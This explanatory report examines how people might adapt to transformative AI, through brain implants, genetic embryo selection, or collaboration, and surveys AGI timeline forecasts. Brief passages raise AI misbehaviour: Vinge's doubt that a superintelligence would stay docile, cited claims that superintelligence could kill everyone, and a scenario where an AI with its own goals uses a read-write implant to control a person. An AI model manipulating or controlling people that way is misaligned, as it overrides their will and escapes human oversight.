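# How humans may adapt to transformative AI: augmentation, collaboration or neither

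## What responses are possible, and to what kind of AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If it comes, people could respond in roughly three ways. They could change their minds and bodies to raise their mental abilities. They could stay as they are and work alongside AI. Or they could do neither, because ordinary life carries on much as before or because they lose control of events. Writers have argued about these possibilities since around 1960.

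How people could respond depends largely on the kind of AI they face. "Transformative" describes an effect on society, not a level of intelligence, so many middling systems in wide use might together be transformative. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined it as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI companies and forecasters more often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the full range of human mental work about as well as people do. They disagree on the details of the definition, which affects when they expect AGI to arrive.

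Near-singularity AI is AI close to the point where it improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or predict the change. Chalmers illustrates this with AI designers that need two years to build computers that run twice as fast. Running on those computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite. Chalmers says physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so the process could leave people far behind before it stopped.

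People disagree about whether such a process would ever start. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers classified about four of 26 commentaries on his article as expressing the view that a singularity is likely, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as rejecting the idea. The commentaries came from a symposium, so the tally is weak evidence of wider expert opinion. Some sceptics argued that human intelligence depends on understanding, a body or a culture, which machines would lack. Chalmers answered that engineers could build in whatever intelligence turns out to need.

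### The three responses

**Cognitive augmentation** means raising a person's mental ability by changing the person, through implants, genes, drugs or uploading. Uploading means running a detailed software copy of a person's brain. A modest, everyday example of augmentation is a student taking a stimulant, hoping to concentrate for longer.

**Human-AI collaboration** means that unaltered people and AI systems share a task, with the person contributing something to the result. For example, a translator collaborates with an AI system by correcting its drafts, but not by approving every draft unread.

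**Neither** covers two very different outcomes. In one, there is little major change. For example, a hairdresser still cuts the same customers' hair in the same town, but AI runs the booking system. The other is disempowerment, in which people live on but lose their economic role and their influence over events. This would be somewhat like living in a town whose only factory has closed, where residents still have homes and pensions, but nobody needs their work and people elsewhere make the important decisions.

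In this report, "augmentation" means a change to the person. An electrode in the brain counts if it raises mental ability, but a spreadsheet or a chatbot does not, however much it helps. By this definition, the familiar promise that AI will "augment workers, not replace them" is about collaboration. The word causes confusion because labour economists also use it for software that makes a worker more productive. In an early example of this broader usage, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) counted language, tools, working methods and training as means of augmentation, and concluded that anyone who functions well in a modern culture is already considerably "augmented". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, found that writers often use "augmented intelligence" and "symbiotic intelligence" interchangeably, while others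 insist on keeping such terms apart.

### From symbiosis to the singularity

The classic description of collaboration is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

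Licklider did not expect symbiosis to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, with symbiosis filling a "fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also described bad partnerships in some large automated systems of his day, where human operators mainly did the jobs engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped".

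Engelbart's plan kept the person in charge. He imagined an architect at a screen who tries out a building on a hillside, while the computer, his "clerk", works out the excavation and warns that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road on midsummer mornings. Engelbart thought raw intelligence was unlikely to be what limits a person's intellectual effectiveness. If he was right, better tools and methods would help people more than better brains would. But his claim is about people who do the thinking themselves, so it is less reassuring once a machine can also do the architect's part.

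In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good claimed at the outset that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

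In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument but did not believe the machine would be docile. He wrote that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also saw three other ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computer networks and their users might together become superhumanly intelligent, interfaces might bind people and computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He called the use of networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely much easier than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and that building on a working mind ought to be easier than understanding the mind and then constructing one from nothing.

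Vinge's list of projects ranged from mixed human-computer chess teams to direct links into the brain, so his idea of amplification covers both collaboration and augmentation. He had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he had given up that hope by the end of the essay. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and Vinge worried that humans have an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, which a mind built from scratch might not have. So far, events have not matched his expectation about which would come first, because AI has advanced much faster than any technology that alters the brain.

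### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers asked what place people would have in a world that already contained AI more intelligent than any of them, and he saw four options. The right-hand column lists the closest match to each among the responses defined above.

| Option | What happens to people | Nearest response |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | They die out | None of the three |
| Isolation | They live on with little or no contact with the AI systems | Little major change, kept up by separation |
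| Inferiority | They share a world with the AI systems, as inferiors | Disempowerment, or collaboration as very junior partners |
| Integration | They become superintelligent themselves | Cognitive augmentation, taken to its limit |

He arrived at integration by ruling out the other options. He thought extinction needed no discussion from a self-interested point of view. Isolation would cut people off from cultural and technological progress elsewhere, and he expected many to find it unattractive. Inferiority might not work, because the AI systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it would threaten to drain human lives of significance. He allowed that inferiority looks better if the AI systems value human happiness above everything else, but he still thought it much preferable to be their peers. His case against inferiority is probably the weakest step in the argument,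 since it will not persuade anyone who doubts that a life loses its significance because someone else is far cleverer.

Chalmers thought that integration would probably, in the long run, require people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of machines to give up their biological brains entirely. Whether anyone would survive this kind of uploading is a hard question. He also conceded that AI research with no human basis might well reach superhuman intelligence first, and that deterring it was probably unrealistic. In that case people would have to be enhanced afterwards, perhaps by AI systems designed with that goal.

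Collaboration barely appears among the four options because the question is about the period after AI has overtaken everyone. Collaboration belongs mostly to the years before that, the interim Licklider described.

Chalmers's argument is about what people should want, and it does not settle what is likely to happen. Integration could be the best option and still arrive too late, or few people might choose it even if it arrives in time.

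### Three tests

To judge what is likely, it helps to put three tests to each response.

- **Is it feasible in time?** The response has to exist, and reach enough people, before AI gets to the level it is supposed to answer. Real improvement can fail this test by being slow. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out to Chalmers that human intelligence is growing anyway, with IQ scores rising about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this comes to 90 points in 300 years, which is nowhere near the distance from mouse to human.
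- **Would it still be useful?** An implant might make someone far more capable than before and still leave that person with nothing to add to what the AI does alone.
- **Would people choose it?** Vinge thought that the economic and military advantages of automation were so compelling that a ban would merely let someone else get there first. That is plausible for governments and firms. It is much less clear that the same pressure would persuade an individual to have brain surgery. Even far milder changes take time: Engelbart observed that new equipment normally enters the market slowly, and that people change their ways of working a little at a time.

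Augmentation and collaboration each have to pass all three tests, but the two forms of "neither" do not. A future with little major change requires no invention, only that AI leaves room for ordinary life. Disempowerment can happen without anyone choosing it.

### How much time is there?

AI is improving quickly, and forecasts of the main milestones differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the length of coding task AI can handle, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines, and a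 third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said superintelligence was possible in a year to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered in April and May 2026, gave a much later median date for AGI of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares that date with the shorter forecasts.

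Part of the gap comes from different targets. An automated coder has to replace software engineers at an AI company, while the institute's AGI has to outperform top-tenth professionals across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee also points to the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so its prediction seems hard to score. The conditions differ too. Since August, AI Futures has based its dates on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

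The AI Futures method can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coders at AI companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. The present speed-up is uncertain: a study by the research group METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these figures were too low, and staff at the AI company Anthropic reported four times. Starting from 1.2 delays the result by only about a year, and a doubling time of ten months delays it to early 2030, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the trend continuing.

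Faster forecasts have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. These results are only a weak reason to treat 2050 as late, because 18 months of progress cannot test a forecast that runs for decades. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

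The likely response depends heavily on when AI overtakes people at most mental work. If that happens around 2030, augmentation would have to rely on methods that are already close to working, since no child born now would have finished primary school. Collaboration would be the main active response because it is available today, but it might last only a few years, and governments would have little time to protect people whose work had lost its value. If it happens in 2050, a child born in 2027 would be 23, implants could go through several generations of development, and working with AI could fill most of a career.

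The possible responses also depend on how uneven AI's abilities are. Turner calls them "spiky" because they are superhuman in parts of mathematics but still weak in some matters of common sense. While they stay uneven, people can fill the gaps, much as Licklider expected them to handle rare situations that programs weren't written to handle. An automated coder in 2028 could therefore leave plenty of other work for people for a while. How long depends on how quickly AI that can write its own software masters everything else. Fast progress would shorten the period of useful collaboration, but it might also bring augmentation closer if the AI systems turned out to be good at neuroscience.

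## Could brain implants let people keep up?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Elon Musk and Sam Altman are the best-known people who hope BCIs will help humans keep up with AI. Musk's company Neuralink makes brain implants, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded a rival called Merge Labs.

Musk explained his reasoning in a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) For an AI that communicates at trillions of bits per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He thinks implants could raise human output by a factor of a thousand to a million, which would help align AI with what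 people collectively want. He did not claim that this was certain.

Merge Labs co-founder Alex Blania holds a similar view. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, he said people would need help to imagine and understand more to get much out of very capable AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express their intent.

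The case rests on three premises:

- Slow input and output are what hold people back.
- An implant can make the channel much wider.
- People with a wide enough channel would stay relevant beside very capable AI.

An implant could work perfectly and still leave its owner thinking no faster than before, so each premise needs its own evidence.

### How an implant reads and writes

When a neuron fires, it briefly changes the voltage around it. **Penetrating electrodes** pick up these changes from inside the brain. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a human hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). The implant sits in the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the brain. To set it up, the user imagines a movement, such as bending a finger, while software learns which pattern of firing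 goes with it. The software then turns those patterns into cursor movements or key presses, and the user watches the screen and corrects mistakes. Electrodes can also stimulate the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Neuralink hopes to do this in the visual cortex to give blind people some sight.

**Surface arrays** lie on the brain without piercing it. This spares the tissue, but each contact picks up the combined activity of many neurons. It is somewhat like listening to a football crowd from outside the stadium, where you can tell that someone has scored but can't follow a conversation. Surface contacts can also stimulate the brain, though less precisely than electrodes placed among the neurons.

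**Ultrasound** can reach much deeper. On its own, it mainly detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the firing of neurons. Merge Labs therefore wants to give neurons proteins that would make their activity visible to ultrasound. Co-founder Sumner Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can see many centimetres into the brain with a resolution of about 100 microns. A piece of brain tissue that size still contains dozens of neurons. Ultrasound can also write to the brain. Several beams meet at one point, where the change in pressure alters how neurons fire. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that genetic engineering might make chosen cells more sensitive to the sound.

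The proteins are the weak point of the ultrasound plan. Getting them into neurons would presumably require gene therapy, and Core Memory reports that no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania himself expects the work to take many years.

### What the devices do now

In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial gathers the evidence a company needs to seek approval to sell a device. LINK is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Recruitment has opened, but Neuralink did not say how many patients it would take, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives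 FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

Neuralink says that more than 30 people have taken part in its studies. The company describes these as early studies in the US, Canada and Britain, according to Mynet's *FDA'dan Neuralink'e onay çıktı! Düşünceyle cihaz kontrolünde önemli adım*. A London hospital has confirmed part of the total, with seven operations there between October and December 2025, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

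Other companies have fewer patients. Paradromics got FDA permission in November 2025 to test its Connexus implant, and the first participant is a Michigan woman who has difficulty speaking. Researchers will follow her for six years. Synchron makes the Stentrode, which sits in a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. It has helped four people with ALS, according to ALS News Today's *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling*. Merge Labs had no device ready for patients when it launched in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's share is undisclosed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

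BCIs can greatly benefit paralysed people by restoring some of the abilities they have lost. Bradford Smith, Neuralink's first participant with ALS, uses his implant to communicate, and a medical student in London uses his for up to 17 hours a day to study.

There is no comparable evidence that brain implants make healthy people more intelligent, and the trials are not designed to test for it. VOICE, Neuralink's speech study, excludes healthy volunteers, according to Syfrah's copy of its registry entry. Norman argues that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", and Musk wants to give paralysed patients faster communication than healthy people have. Both could be right about communication, but a device that replaces someone's hands need not improve their reasoning. Good evidence of cognitive augmentation would be healthy people solving harder problems with an implant than they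 can with the same software on a screen.

### How fast is an implant?

Tesla North, a news site that follows Musk's companies, reports in *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) that Neuralink participants have typed at 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and that the company is aiming for 140. The figures are Neuralink's own claims.

Converting words into bits makes this easier to compare with other ways of communicating. English text carries roughly 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, since readers can guess much of it from context, and *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* cites an estimate of 1.3. By the usual typing convention of five characters to a word, 40 words per minute is 200 characters per minute, or 3.3 per second. At 1.3 bits per character, that is about 4 bits per second. The typing and reading speeds below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

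| Activity | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with a Neuralink implant, as reported | 40 | 4 |
| Typing fast on a keyboard | 80 | 9 |
| Conversation, and Neuralink's target | 140 | 15 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 26 |

So the implant is a great help to someone who cannot move, but a healthy person would do better with a keyboard. Even if Neuralink reaches its target, the implant will only match the speed of ordinary speech. The exact figure for speech depends on whether one measures it by words or by sounds. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites about 13 bits per second for words, close to the table's figure, and about 39 for sounds.

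Musk predicted in 2024 that implants might reach a megabit per second in five years, about 230,000 times the rate in the top row. His shorter-range forecasts have been optimistic too. He hoped to have ten patients by the end of 2024, but Smith was the third when his story became public in 2025, according to ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*.

Musk's estimate of less than one bit per second over a whole day is plausible. Someone who speaks 10,000 words in a day sends about 65,000 bits, or 0.75 bits per second averaged over the day's 86,400 seconds. But the average is this low mainly because people spend most of the day asleep, listening or quiet, and a faster channel does not help when they have nothing to say.

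### Is thought faster than speech?

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act at only about 10 bits per second, while their senses gather about a billion. The paper gives reasons to doubt that people think much faster than they can speak, so a faster link between brain and computer may not help much.

The lower figure is an average over many activities, including typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes. It counts only the choices that affect the result, such as which key a typist hits, but not how hard. The higher figure is the output of the colour-sensing cells in one eye. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, a later paper, sets out the calculation. About 6 million cells each put out about 270 bits per second, which makes 1.6 billion in all. The brain somehow reduces this input to the few bits a typist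 needs to choose the next key.

If thought runs at around 10 bits per second, speech can already carry most of it. Zheng and Meister half-joked that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually be about as fast as talking on the phone.

Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in fast implants, replied that the argument holds only if 10 bits per second captures the full range of human experience. Moving a body involves constant feedback between the senses and the muscles, which is part of what people experience. This is a fair point about experience, but it gives little support to Musk's argument, because a richer experience need not contain more ideas or decisions to send. Another Paradromics article is much less favourable to the idea of transcendence through implants. It says that if human behaviour stays under 100 bits per second, a device with complete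 access to someone's thoughts could send everything the person wants to do over a 1959 telephone modem.

A better reply is that the measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts this and leaves open how fast any such stream runs. He still expects diminishing returns, partly because the brain evolved to control a body. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their rhythms run at similar frequencies. One suggested explanation is that the muscles these brains control work at similar speeds.

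Jiang also points out that reading more of a person's brain activity does not necessarily convey more of what they want to say. An implant might pick up a word someone is considering, reading silently or trying not to say. The person still has to decide which words to endorse, and that takes attention. For instance, someone drafting an angry reply to a colleague would not want the device to send every version that came to mind.

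Better decoding can still help by reducing errors and guessing the next word, so the user makes fewer selections. But even if thought were ten times faster than Zheng and Meister's estimate, it would run at only 100 bits per second, one ten-thousandth of the megabit per second Musk predicted. The evidence suggests that, for healthy people, the channel between brain and computer is not the main limit.

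### Could an implant load knowledge into the brain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, are also sceptical about using implants for input. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that screens already send information from the internet into people's brains, and that the eyes handle this part well. They argue that to beat reading, an implant would have to connect new information with what the person already believes and can do, and that nobody is close to knowing the "data format" in which brains hold any of this.

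Jiang uses the example of a pianist to show how hard it would be to transfer physical skills. Copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another would work only if it suited the second person's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether facts might be easier to write into the brain than skills, and thinks stimulation might help people learn faster. Faster learning would be valuable, but it falls far short of putting an education directly into the brain.

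The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, lists other possible benefits, including instant access to facts, a better memory and sending a mental model directly to another person. Instant access to facts would add little to what a phone already offers. Holding 11 items in mind at once instead of seven would be real augmentation, because it could change how well someone reasons. But according to the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, nobody knows how to write computer code that transforms brain signals in ways that are useful to the brain.

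### Would more connections solve the problem?

Benson-Tilsen wants intelligence amplification to succeed because he thinks humanity needs much smarter people to survive AGI. But in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he is pessimistic about today's implants. They provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so adding more of them would do a lot of damage.

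His figure of a million is a rough guess based on how the brain is built. About half of the human brain consists of long-range wiring, compared with a tenth in rodents, which suggests that communication between distant regions matters for intelligence. Wires carry signals faster than nerve fibres, so millions of artificial links within one brain might make it work better.

Getting from 1,024 electrodes to a million would take ten doublings, or 20 years if the number doubled every two years. That is much too slow if AI overtakes people around 2030. There are also fewer working connections than electrodes. Musk said that only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working in the first patient, and about 400 in the second.

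The most promising way around the damage is to connect to the brain through living neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body sit on the brain's surface and grow connections into it. A camera reads the neurons' activity, and light switches them on. In Neuralink's experiments, 11 mice learned to control a tone with the activity of the grafted cells, and as a group they did better than chance by the third day of training. Sending information into the brain was harder, and only three of seven mice learned to respond to it.

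Science Corporation, founded by former Neuralink staff, is working on a similar device. It placed about 90,000 mouse neurons in a grid of tiny wells, and five of nine mice learned to report when light activated the neurons. The company hopes to test such a device in a person within 16 months. Neuralink has not said whether it is still pursuing the idea. These results show that living cells can carry signals into and out of a brain, but the tasks were very simple, and no animal got better at solving problems in general.

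Benson-Tilsen thinks linking two brains is more promising than linking a brain to a computer. Electrodes would read signals from one person's neurons and pass them to another person's. Neurons already organise themselves around signals from other neurons, so engineers might not need to work out how the brain encodes information first. He guesses that this could also work with about a hundredth as many connections, or some 10,000, only about ten times as many as the N1 has.

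The benefits are uncertain, though. He doubts that two linked people would necessarily be much better at hard philosophical problems than two people talking. Two scientists might usefully share a hunch that neither could put into words, but they would still have only two human brains, and artificial links would not carry all the feedback that passes between natural neurons.

### Would a working implant keep people relevant?

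Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford launched the Model T. They argue that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car might be possible in principle, but nobody would build one before the racing car, or even at around the same time. Vinge, by contrast, expected amplifying people to be easier than building AI.

Brains might be easier to improve than horses, so the analogy doesn't prove him wrong, but AI's lead so far supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what difference it would make if a person could control ten computers by thought when an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster. They worry too that discoveries about the brain's data format would help AI researchers before they helped anyone with an implant.

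A one-off improvement would not last long either. As niplav points out, if an implant makes someone twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. If human abilities had to keep up with the length of coding tasks AI can do, which doubles every four months, even a thousandfold improvement would match only ten doublings, or less than four years of progress. Once the AI is better than the person at most of a task, waiting for the person slows it down.

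Supporters can reply that AI would be part of the implant. OpenAI expects AI to interpret users' intent from weak and noisy signals, so a person might only need to start a thought for the system to finish it. This should make implants more useful, but AI could also finish a typed sentence, so it is not much of a reason to have surgery. And as the AI fills in more of the thought, less of the result comes from the person.

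Musk's other answer doesn't require people to match AI at thinking. He suggested that humans might still matter as a "source of will", supplying the goals while machines work out how to achieve them. This is more plausible, but people can state most goals without a megabit connection. For example, a town can ask for a new hospital in one sentence.

An implant could still help AI learn in more detail what people want. niplav describes a system that shows someone possible outcomes and reads how desirable they find each one, which might reveal preferences they would struggle to put into words. This would help only if the AI aimed to act on those preferences. An AI with other goals would have a reason to exclude the person, and if the implant could write to the brain as well as read it, the AI might use it to control them.

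Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to be augmented because they think smarter people might help humanity find a way to avoid the danger from superintelligence, though they do not expect anyone to compete with it. Benson-Tilsen has the same hope, but expects to get smarter people through genetics rather than brain implants.

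## Could biology make people smarter in time?

Biological augmentation would change a person's genes or brain chemistry instead of wiring the brain to a machine. Genetic methods have a big advantage over implants because they don't require understanding how the brain thinks. Researchers can compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test scores, find the variants that go with higher scores, and favour those variants in a future child. The main drawback is the wait for that child to grow up.

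A common objection is that evolution would already have made any easy improvement to the brain. Writers call this Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", whose artificial boost in intelligence does not last. As Benson-Tilsen states it, any change that evolution could have made to the brain but didn't must either reduce people's chances of passing on their genes or have no effect on them.

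The law leaves some room for improvement. A genetic change could make people better at physics and still die out because it didn't help them have more children. Some old drawbacks also matter less now. For example, a brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but a well-fed person could fuel it by eating a little more. And natural selection is too weak to remove every slightly harmful mutation, so stronger selection could remove more of them.

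### Choosing between embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one and read the DNA. Software then adds up thousands of small genetic effects into a **polygenic score**. The parents choose the embryo with the best score, and nobody alters its DNA.

Three numbers determine how much this raises IQ on average, compared with picking an embryo at random:

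- **The best of the batch.** The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation measures spread, and for IQ it is 15 points.
- **The score's accuracy.** This is the correlation between the score and IQ, which is the square root of the share of variation the score explains. If the score explains 12 per cent, the accuracy is about 0.35.
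- **The spread between siblings.** Genetic variance among children of the same parents is half of that in the population, so the standard deviation is √½, or 0.71, times as large.

The gain is therefore 1.54 × 0.35 × 0.71 × 15, or a little under 6 IQ points. Each additional embryo adds less, so twenty would give only about 7 points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev says in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for an IVF patient.

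The sum also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as between strangers, which is often false. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that people who are genetically alike tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, so part of what a score picks up is not biological. That part doesn't help parents choose between embryos that will grow up in the same home. Gusev reports that the IQ score available when he wrote explained only 4.9 per cent of the variation within families. He puts the limit for any score of this type at 14 per cent, which would give a gain of about 6 points.

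Earlier estimates were higher because they assumed better scores. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern calculated an upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten embryos, from evidence that common variants explain at least a third of the variation in measured intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered what selection might eventually achieve. Their simulation gave 11.5 points for the best of ten, assuming that predicted IQ would vary between embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. By the formula above, a score would have to explain about half of all variation in IQ to produce that spread. Even so, they did not expect selection alone to have drastic effects within 50 years.

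| Estimate | Variation explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gusev, score available when he wrote | 4.9% | about 3.6 points (calculated here) |
| Gusev, best possible score | 14% | 6 points |
| Gwern, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | about 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |

### What companies sell

Several companies already offer embryo scores. Herasight screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity as well as health risks, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026). Nucleus Genomics screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Live Science lists Orchid and Genomic Prediction as competitors.

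Nucleus makes the most striking claim. When it launched a set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026, it advertised a difference of 14 IQ points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). That is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Without testing, parents would expect an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the expected gain from testing is half as large. The company's white paper estimates this gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated about 3 points with ten and 2.5 with five.

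Nucleus says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variation in ability between siblings. If that is right, the formula confirms the 7-point gain. But the figure has been corrected for noise in the intelligence test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. The test's reliability is only about 0.6, so without the correction the figure would be 11-12 per cent and the gain about 5.5 points. The correction is reasonable, because genes affect someone's ability and not their luck on the day, but it makes the headline number depend on an estimate of how noisy the test is.

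Without the correction, Nucleus's result falls just below the limit Gusev calculated, so the company and its critics disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether it is worth having. Gusev notes that when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average. The comparison is a little unfair to a 6-point gain, because a real gain in ability would last, unlike the effect of a bad day. Still, any one family would find 6 points hard to notice, because the child's eventual IQ could easily be 15 points above or below the prediction.

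The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, objected to a different claim, recommending that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. By a rough calculation, a score that explains 19 per cent of the variation between siblings would put two of them in the right order about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With ten embryos, the top-scoring one will often not be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker found no ruling by November.

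The company has a better reply to the criticism about social circumstances. It tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, and siblings mostly share a home, a neighbourhood and a social class. The score still predicted differences between them. However, all the siblings had European ancestry, and Live Science warns that polygenic scores work poorly for people whose ancestry is missing from the data.

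A problem that is harder to dismiss comes from a study of British data that Gusev describes. In it, the effects of genetic variants on a person's own IQ tended to be the opposite of those associated with the same variants in that person's parents. Gusev doubts that the variants really work in opposite directions. He thinks the result more likely comes from confounding that researchers do not yet understand, which could distort the scores for several generations.

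American doctors and regulators have so far done little to slow sales. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that the technology is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet, but neither the society nor the advertising watchdog can ban it. An opinion piece in Live Science calls the field dangerously underregulated. Nucleus had raised about $32 million by January 2025, roughly an eighth of what Merge Labs raised for brain implants in its first round.

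### Stronger genetic methods

Embryo selection is limited to the embryos two parents produce. In **iterated embryo selection**, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, grow stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process many times. Each round would be equivalent to a human generation but take a fraction of the time. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations.

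The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. The median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells by 2033, according to the same page. One birth would show only that a single round can work.

Benson-Tilsen suggests versions that would need far fewer embryos. In iterated meiotic selection, researchers would repeatedly put cells in a dish through meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm and shuffles the parents' DNA, and keep the best cells each time. In chromosome selection, they would choose the best individual chromosomes and combine them in one cell.

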